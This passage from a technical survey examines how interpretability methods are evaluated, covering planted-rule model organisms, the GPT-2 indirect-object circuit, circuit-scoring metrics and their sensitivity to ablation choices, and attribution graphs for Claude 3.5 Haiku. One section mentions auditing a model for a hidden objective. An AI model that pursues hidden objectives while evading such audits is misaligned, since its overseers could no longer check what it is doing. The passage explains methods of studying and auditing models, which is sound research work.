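Naming the fields cannot distinguish one path from another either, because every path through a planted tree tests the same fields. The correct list is therefore the same for every car, whereas in Lahiri and Edakunni's trees it could differ between items. The researchers also base the answer key on outputs. They count a field as relevant if changing it alone alters the answer more than 1% of the time, which would exclude a field that the tree tests but that has no effect on the answer.

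Accuracy on the other 90 cases is also an output-based score, and a wrong rule can do well on it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the RelP agent five times on one depth-3 copy, whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower.

| Run | Fields in the rule that GPT-5.1 wrote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | interior, price | 0.76 |
| 2 | interior, price, fuel economy | 0.87 |
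| 3 | interior, condition, drivetrain | 0.47 |
| 4 | fuel economy | 0.57 |
| 5 | interior, price | 0.77 |

No run found the full rule. The most accurate run relied on price, which the true rule ignores, and left out horsepower. The run that named only a correct field was 30 points less accurate. On a copy of depth 1, all five runs found the rule and scored 1.00. Averaging over many copies, as Zhong and colleagues do, reduces this noise when comparing tools, but a single score of 0.87 is weak evidence of whether the rule behind it is right.

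### Failure in a favourable setting

Zhong and colleagues accept that their setting is artificial but argue, much as Lindner and Gupta and their colleagues do, that failure in it is still informative. The rules are short, the fields are labeled, and the ground truth is known, so an auditor looking for a hidden objective in a larger model would face a harder problem.

The reply is reasonable for the tools as the experiment used them, but the setting was less favourable to some tools than to others. The sparse autoencoders and the features for circuit tracing came from the original Gemma model, before it was trained on the rules. The circuit graphs were so large that the researchers had to filter and shorten them to fit GPT-5.1's input limit. The results therefore do not show whether better features or a better presentation would have helped.

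Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the training of some car-purchase copies to keep them closer to the original model, but report no significant benefit. In one of these tests, with web text and trees of up to depth 3, the logit lens scored 82.8%, compared with 78.4% for the cases alone. The gap may be due to chance, since the test used only 60 copies, but it is larger than the logit lens showed in any of the main conditions.

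The training may also have damaged the copies. Wang and colleagues found that 80 of the car-purchase copies trained without explanations kept only about 86% of the original model's score on a test of chat quality. They retrained a counterpart to each on the same rule with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, and recovered much of the loss. The logit lens improved most on the copies that regained the most general knowledge and chat quality. After accounting for tree depth, changes in four quality measures together explained 25% of the variation in how the logit lens's accuracy changed, compared with 1% for the plain gradient. This is a correlation, and no single measure was significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that the logit lens's poor result may partly reflect how the copies were trained.

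The gradient methods may not succeed on other models either. Each field appears in the prompt as a few words, so the experimenter can score a field by adding up the scores of its words. But if a model judged whether a car was overpriced for its age, no single field would correspond to that judgement, and importance scores for price and year would not show how the model had combined them.

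## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and the scores used to judge circuits

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit for a behaviour the model learned through ordinary training rather than from a planted rule. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary", the indirect object, over "John". Researchers have studied this circuit more than any other in a language model. They have no ground truth to check it against, so they judge it largely by scores computed from ablations.

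### From the repeated name to the answer

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the work passes from head to head:

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous-token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", meaning that they give its position a large weight. Induction heads attend to "went", using the record from step 1. Both kinds of head pass on a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
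3. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and bring the signal to the end of the sentence.
4. Also at "to", name-mover heads copy a name to the output. The signal from step 3 steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

These steps involve 16 heads. The full circuit has 26 because it also includes eight backup name movers and two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

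Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over sentences built from 15 templates, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They let this change reach only a chosen receiver, such as the name movers, without passing through other heads. A sharp fall in the logit difference meant that the connection mattered.

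They also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on, by replacing the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the original names with the first "John" and "Mary" swapped, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". The heads therefore pass on mainly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. This is some of the paper's best evidence about the decision path, because it shows what an intermediate signal contains and not only whether a head matters.

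Under the proposed rule, the model identifies the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" in 23.4% of cases, while adding another sentence about John did so in only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result supports the rule but gives little evidence about which heads carry it out.

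The account is also known to be incomplete, because it covers only attention heads and the model cannot do the task when all MLP layers after the first are ablated.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and K a set of components. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, and C∖K is the circuit without K. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information and removes the information about which name is repeated. They proposed three criteria:

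- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The first criterion compares only outputs, so it is much narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. "Circuit score" is a clearer name for the number it produces. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

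Completeness is meant to detect omissions that the circuit score misses. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. A proposed circuit that includes only one of them gets a perfect circuit score, even though the model runs both. If K is that whole sub-circuit, removing K from the proposed circuit leaves nothing, while removing it from the model leaves the other sub-circuit, which still performs the task. The resulting difference in performance shows that the proposed circuit is incomplete.

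The indirect-object circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues removed random subsets and whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, and their scores stayed close. But when they chose the heads to remove one at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Every head met a low bar for minimality, changing the circuit's score by at least 1% of the original logit difference when removed along with some set of other heads.

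A circuit can score well without being complete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and three other heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so it did better than the full circuit on the first criterion. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but both did about equally badly under the targeted search.

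Later work usually puts the scores on a common scale. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use

circuit score = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the measure of performance and ∅ is the model with every component under study ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. This version of completeness is easier to compute, but it covers only the case where K is the whole circuit. The targeted search found its largest failures by trying other sets.

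### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy "Mary" instead. Of the eight heads they labelled as backups, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject. One of the negative name movers also began to contribute to the right answer. They suggest that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

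A backup can hide the importance of the head it replaces, much as input b hid the importance of a in the three-input program. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. A test that removes Suzy's throw would therefore fail to show that her rock broke the bottle.

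They measured the same effect in GPT-2. When they patched each group alone, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. A researcher who ranked heads this way would put the backups above the heads that normally do most of the copying. They then repeated the measurement while holding some later components at their original values to keep them from compensating. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which agrees with the account by Wang and colleagues.

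Whether backup heads belong in an explanation depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to stop the model from completing these sentences has to know about them. They matter much less to the decision path on one ordinary sentence, because most of their effect appears only after an ablation. A circuit found by ablation can therefore combine steps from the original run with steps that the ablation caused.

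### How the ablation changes the score

The figure of 87% also depends on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or entire routes through the network
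- the replacement value
- the word positions at which to ablate
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. They then varied the test of the indirect-object circuit, with these results:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit score |
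|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate outside heads and connections at every word position, without distinguishing positions within the circuit | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of dividing the averages | Higher |

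Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave "Mary" a larger advantage than the whole model did.

The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives a seemingly perfect 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real sentences, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

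This sensitivity arises partly because different ablations remove different information. In the compiled network that calculates the fraction of x's, for example, the attention head takes positions from the input. Positions are the same for every sequence of a given length, so replacing the input's signal with one from another sequence of that length leaves them intact, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the signal to zero removes the positions, and the connection then seems essential.

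An earlier comparison of three circuit-finding methods had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, but the methods ablated by substituting activations from other inputs. None of them recovered the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match this ablation, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation.

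That conclusion is right for circuits defined by ablation scores, but the compiled network's path is the same whichever test is used. The head uses the positions on every run. An ablation that preserves them misses this step because it is the same for every input. For GPT-2, averaging over sentences with other names likely hides whatever makes the model output a name at all and reveals only how it chooses between names.

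### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A score that shifts with the method could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks. Ten came from InterpBench, and the other four used ordinarily trained language models with circuits that people had already proposed: the indirect-object task, Greater-Than (completing a range of years with a later year), Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function) and Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters).

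They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model. Each circuit S received two measurements:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's)

Q(S) = share of the circuit's answers that match the model's.

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so a higher F means a closer match. F was calculated on 100 validation prompts and Q on 100 different prompts. For Q, signals outside the circuit were always replaced with signals from other prompts (resampling). For F, they were replaced using resampling, averages or zeros. On Greater-Than, Q is the share of answers that are valid later years, whether or not the model gave the same answer.

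A pair of circuits is misranked if B has the higher Q but W has the higher F:

Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B).

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took each known or proposed circuit and replaced between one component and 75% of its components with others from outside it. In the second, they ran four circuit-finding methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the edge version of subnetwork probing) 30 times each on every task and compared circuits from the same method. The table shows the results for the four language-model tasks. Each cell gives the share of misranked pairs, then the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher F in those pairs.

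| Circuits compared | F with resampling | F with averages | F with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Edited, Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Edited, Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
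| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Found by subnetwork probing, edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

F's errors were most serious with zero ablation. On edited Greater-Than circuits, it ranked more than half of the pairs in the wrong order, and following its rankings lost an average of 25.5 points. In one InterpBench task, F with zero ablation misranked 71.7% of comparisons with the known circuit, with an average loss of 61 points. With resampling, it misranked 1.1%, with an average loss of 0.07 points. These InterpBench comparisons come closest to testing path recovery, because researchers trained the network to follow the reference circuit. They are strong evidence against zero ablation but rather weak evidence against resampling.

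With resampling, F misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs of discovered circuits, depending on the method, but the average losses were only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Geng and colleagues tried three replacement prompts for each of the 100 test prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, such a loss amounts to about three to six answers out of 300. Since F and Q also come from different prompts, chance probably explains some of the misrankings between nearly equal circuits. It is unlikely to explain every misranking, because among edited circuits for the four tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling involved a loss of at least five points.

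The two measures can also disagree without any sampling error. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.55 and the alternative 0.45. One circuit gives 0.95 and 0.05, so it returns the same answer, but its KL divergence from the model is 0.69. Another gives 0.48 and 0.52, so it returns the other answer, but its divergence is 0.01. F ranks the second circuit higher, while Q ranks the first higher. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. They also tried basing F on differences between scores or probabilities, and these two formulas misranked pairs from the four tasks at similar rates under resampling.

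Their own explanation is what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit depend on signals from outside it, which the ablation replaces. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacement signals rather than because it does what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs from the discovery experiment that were misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss of at least 0.5 points. They then restored randomly chosen outside signals to their values in the intact model, making up to 50 attempts per pair. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one attempt reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals, typically 17 connections into a single component, was enough.

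This shows that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals, sometimes on very few of them. It is less clear that the distortion made F wrong and left Q right. With resampling, Q comes from the same kind of altered run as F. Geng and colleagues also point out that the restored signals may contain information the circuit would not have computed itself. Some of the reversals could be luck, given so many attempts per case, although the second set of prompts guards against this.

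The study's main limit is its standard for a better circuit. Q measures agreement with the model's answers when everything outside the circuit is ablated (or, for Greater-Than, the share of valid answers). The experiment therefore shows that two output measures conflict, but it does not directly measure path recovery. Geng and colleagues note that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. On Docstring, the circuit that people had proposed matched only 34% of the model's answers, while circuits from subnetwork probing averaged 37%. The probing circuits are better by this standard, but the comparison does not show that they describe the model's steps more accurately.

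### Pathways that were inactive in the original run

Experimenters can test part of path recovery without ground truth by checking whether the units in a proposed pathway were active when the model processed the original input. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) did this for image classifiers. Earlier researchers had looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the network's response to an image, and presented that set as the image's critical pathway.

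Removing one unit can switch on another. For example, a unit might return u − v when this is positive and 0 otherwise. When u and v are both 1, this unit returns 0. If the search removes the unit that supplies v, v becomes 0 and the first unit returns 1. The search can then keep the first unit because it helps preserve the output, even though it sent no signal in the original run.

Khakzar and colleagues designed a search to favour such cases. It preserves the output but always removes active units. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the VGG-16 network, about 69% of the units in the resulting pathways had originally been inactive. This shows that preserving the output is not a sufficient test, but does not measure how often ordinary methods fail. An existing method, which learns how strongly to keep each unit, did much better when it started with every unit fully on, though about 8% of the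 units it selected had been inactive.

They propose selecting units by their estimated contribution to the response in the original network, which gives every inactive unit a contribution of zero. This rules out the newly activated units but may exclude too much. A network can represent an applicant's failed income test by keeping a unit at zero, and the decision may depend on that. An inactive unit can therefore belong to a decision path, but only with the value it had in the original run, because a pathway that needs the unit to be active describes a different computation.

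The same check would be useful for circuits in language models. Researchers could compare each component's activations in the ablated model with those in the intact one. If the circuit scored high but the activations were very different, that would suggest the circuit reaches the answer in a different way than the intact model does.

### Whether a task has a circuit of its own

Each input has its own decision path, and a circuit such as the one for indirect objects summarises the paths for many inputs. This summary is useful only if the model handles those inputs in much the same way. Researchers also learn little about a task from its circuit if the same components appear in the circuits for every other task.

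Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both conditions on six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task circuit consists of the components that appear for at least half of the prompts. If T is the task circuit and Cᵢ the set for prompt i, then

reuse = average over prompts of |T ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

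When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the median reuse was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. The circuits were consistent but not specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks contained many of the same MLP blocks, and removing those blocks damages almost anything the model does.

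Single neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but median reuse was only 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP. Low reuse alone doesn't show whether the model uses different neurons for different prompts or the attribution scores for single neurons are too noisy to identify the same ones each time.

The choice of method affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the share of components in either circuit that appear in both. At the level of heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Two lists that differ as much as the EAP-IG and RelP circuits can't both be complete lists of the components a model uses for a task.

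*Slaying the Hydra* reports a related problem for attention heads. On one model, Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that a version of EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted the intended task about as well as the best methods did. But for three of the five tasks, removing these heads did more damage to the other tasks on average.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question the assumption that each task has one mechanism. They began by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The table gives the circuit scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a score of 1 matches the full model.

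| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks barely work on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. It is largely the two separate circuits combined. Of its connections, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who did not know about the mixture could not tell from the high scores that the circuit combined two others.

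Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an indirect-object sentence or making it passive. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, including GPT-2 small. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. On the indirect-object task, the circuits transferred both ways in only 3 of 21 pairs, and neither way in 4.

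The 7 complete failures are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but 7 is a small number. A one-way failure could also mean that one variant needs all the steps of the other plus some more. Each circuit contained only the 5% of connections that ranked highest, so the two circuits could omit different parts of a shared mechanism. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the 26 heads found on 15 templates explain every sentence of this kind. Several mechanisms may also contribute to the wide variation between sentences that Miller and colleagues found, although that circuit's scores varied even within a narrow set of templates.

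Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores and then finding one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms. This caution is appropriate because the reliability of the methods used to group the prompts and test the circuits is in doubt.

### Where the MIB benchmark stands

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a common benchmark for such methods, with four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts of the model to keep did best on this track. The other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a chosen intermediate variable. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions in the activations correspond to the variable, did best on this one,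 while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons.

Later entries have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, the most effective ways to find circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable. Methods that allowed non-linear relationships brought substantial gains in locating variables. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

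The second track is closer to path recovery, because entrants must locate a particular intermediate result. The experimenter then changes that result and checks whether the output changes as expected, much as Wang and colleagues did with the position of the repeated name. The circuit track scored entries by the area under the curve of circuit scores across circuit sizes, so a high ranking on that track has the same weaknesses as the circuit score.

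Researchers also summarise that curve in two ways that can disagree. If f(k) is the circuit score when the circuit contains a share k of the model, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. A circuit that scores 0.9 at every size has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1, while one that scores 1.5 at every size has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. The second circuit has the better CPR, although it imitates the model less closely. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2's negative name movers.

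Which method leads MIB's circuit track depends on whether a circuit should get credit for outperforming the model it is supposed to explain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method, JuntaLearner, with the recent method Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the model's performance. JuntaLearner had the higher 1 − CMD, with a total of 9.1 over the 12 combinations, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution. JuntaLearner's figures come from its developers and from a single run without tuning.

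## Attribution graphs that trace a single answer

Circuit tracing follows a single answer to a single prompt, instead of looking for components that many prompts share. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method produces an attribution graph, in which arrows connect intermediate signals and the number on each arrow shows how much one signal contributed to the next. The graph looks much like a decision path, but it describes a substitute for the model that may work differently.

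### Building the graph

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a more readable replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, are learned detectors inside the network, not parts of the input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. They train the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once.

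The researchers built transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%.

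To trace an answer, the experimenter then does the following:

1. Run the model on the prompt and replace each MLP output with the transcoder's version.
2. Add an error term wherever the two versions differ, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.
3. Compute the direct effect of each feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output.
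4. Prune the parts that have little influence on the output.

After the second step, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt. Each feature's input is also a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If aₛ is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to feature t, then

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

input to t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all earlier nodes s.

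For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of these contributions and divide each by the total for its target. The resulting table N gives the share of each node's input that comes from each other node. Influence along routes of any length is then

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, N covers routes of one step, N² covers routes of two steps, and so on. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. Finally, a person reads examples of text that activate each surviving feature, labels the features and groups similar ones.

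### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could work out the state first or have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

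After fixing their labels and groups, the researchers tested the route in Haiku itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a version of the prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

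This swap is good evidence that Haiku has a signal for the state and can use it to choose a capital, but weaker evidence about how much of the original answer came through that signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas features add 2 to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 3. Replacing the Texas features with equally strong California features would leave "Austin" ahead, 3 to 2. But if the experimenter adds the California features and sets the Texas features to the negative of their original value, the score for "Austin" falls to 1, and "Sacramento" wins with 2. The swap then succeeds even though the shortcut supplied most of the original score for "Austin".

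Ameisen and colleagues report that they often need negative values like these to change a model's output, because setting a feature to zero has too little effect. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

### How much of the computation is readable

The exact match between the substitute's output and the model's is no evidence for the graph, because the error terms guarantee it. A transcoder whose features never activated would match equally well, with the error terms supplying every MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much influence comes from readable nodes, meaning features and input tokens. If eₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from error terms, then

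completeness = Σ influence(t) × (1 − eₜ) / Σ influence(t)

replacement = share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens without starting at an error term.

Influence here means a node's influence on the output, and the output's own influence is set to 1. Suppose a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each feature and the output get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error term. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because an error can enter at any of three points.

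The research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the attribution graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer graph probably does better on replacement because its paths are shorter.

Pruning lowers these scores because the researchers count the removed nodes as errors. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes gave 0.87. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams that people draw from the pruned graphs, such as the one for Dallas, because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting steps, like recognising that a prompt is a maths problem.

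### Whether the substitute works as the model does

A high completeness score means the substitute's computation is readable, but the model may compute the same result differently. Suppose a model's first MLP layer copies the input x to u, its second copies u to v, and the output is v. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce both layers with one feature that reads x and writes it to both u and v. It would have no error on any input, so both scores would be 1. Yet its graph would run from x through one feature to the output and would not show that v depends on u.

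Changing that feature would not reveal the mistake. Setting it to zero removes u and v together, so the output falls to zero, as the graph predicts. The mistake would show up if only u were set to zero, because the model's output would fall to zero while the substitute's stayed at x. But u is not a separate node in the graph, so an experimenter who tests only the graph's features would never try this.

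Something similar may happen in practice. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph could not show. Ameisen and colleagues consider the shorter graph easier to read but acknowledge that it would be unfaithful if the model itself contains this reinforcing loop.

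They compared the substitute with the model in several ways:

| Comparison | Error terms included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether both give the same most likely next token | No | 50% of prompts |
| A feature's influence on a later one in the graph, and the effect of ablating it in the model | Yes | Spearman correlation of 0.72 |
| Direction of the changes one layer after the same perturbation | Yes | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
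| Difference between those changes | Yes | Normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

The 50% figure comes from the research model on fairly hard prompts, which it answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The correlation of 0.72 across 20 prompts is encouraging, but it compares only the sizes of the effects, so it cannot detect a connection with the wrong sign.

The perturbation comparisons are more demanding because they include random changes as well as changes to features in the graph. The substitute and the model still respond similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grow considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response. The evidence is therefore better for individual links than for the long chains that a decision path may need.

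### What one successful intervention confirms

Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. The experimenter inhibits A, and B weakens. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this result is almost guaranteed. They calculated the link from A to B using the model's weights and frozen attention patterns, and their intervention uses the same frozen patterns. It also fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are certain to change by the predicted direct effect. The experimenter learns more by checking whether C and the word change as well.

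Even that would leave other parts of the graph untested. If the word becomes less likely, A matters to the answer, but its effect may have bypassed B or C. To test the order, the experimenter would also have to hold B at its original value while inhibiting A, and check whether the effect on C disappears. The published tests are coarser, since Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and checked the direction of the effects. They first tried several layers and chose the one with the largest effect.

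In their addition example, one test fit an explanation that a second test contradicted. Given 36 + 59, Haiku appears to use one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit and kept the tens digit from the other routes. If so, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, which doesn't fit this account of how it computes the last digit. The two kinds of route may well be real, though, since suppressing one left the other mostly intact.

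### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present their published examples as successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe several causes of failure.

The most serious limitation is that the method freezes attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model answers "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the model's answer, B, to a feature that marked B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified B as correct.

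For the same reason, a graph of GPT-2's indirect-object task would leave out the signal that steers the name movers away from "John".

Error terms can also hide the path. When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusing.

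Another problem is that the graph shows only active features, though inactive ones can also help explain an answer. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and it answers partly because familiar names suppress them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

A feature's label can be wrong even when the graph's connections are right. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature was for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct this by testing every pair of two-digit numbers, but no such complete test exists for a feature about refusals.

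### Predictions and results in an image generator

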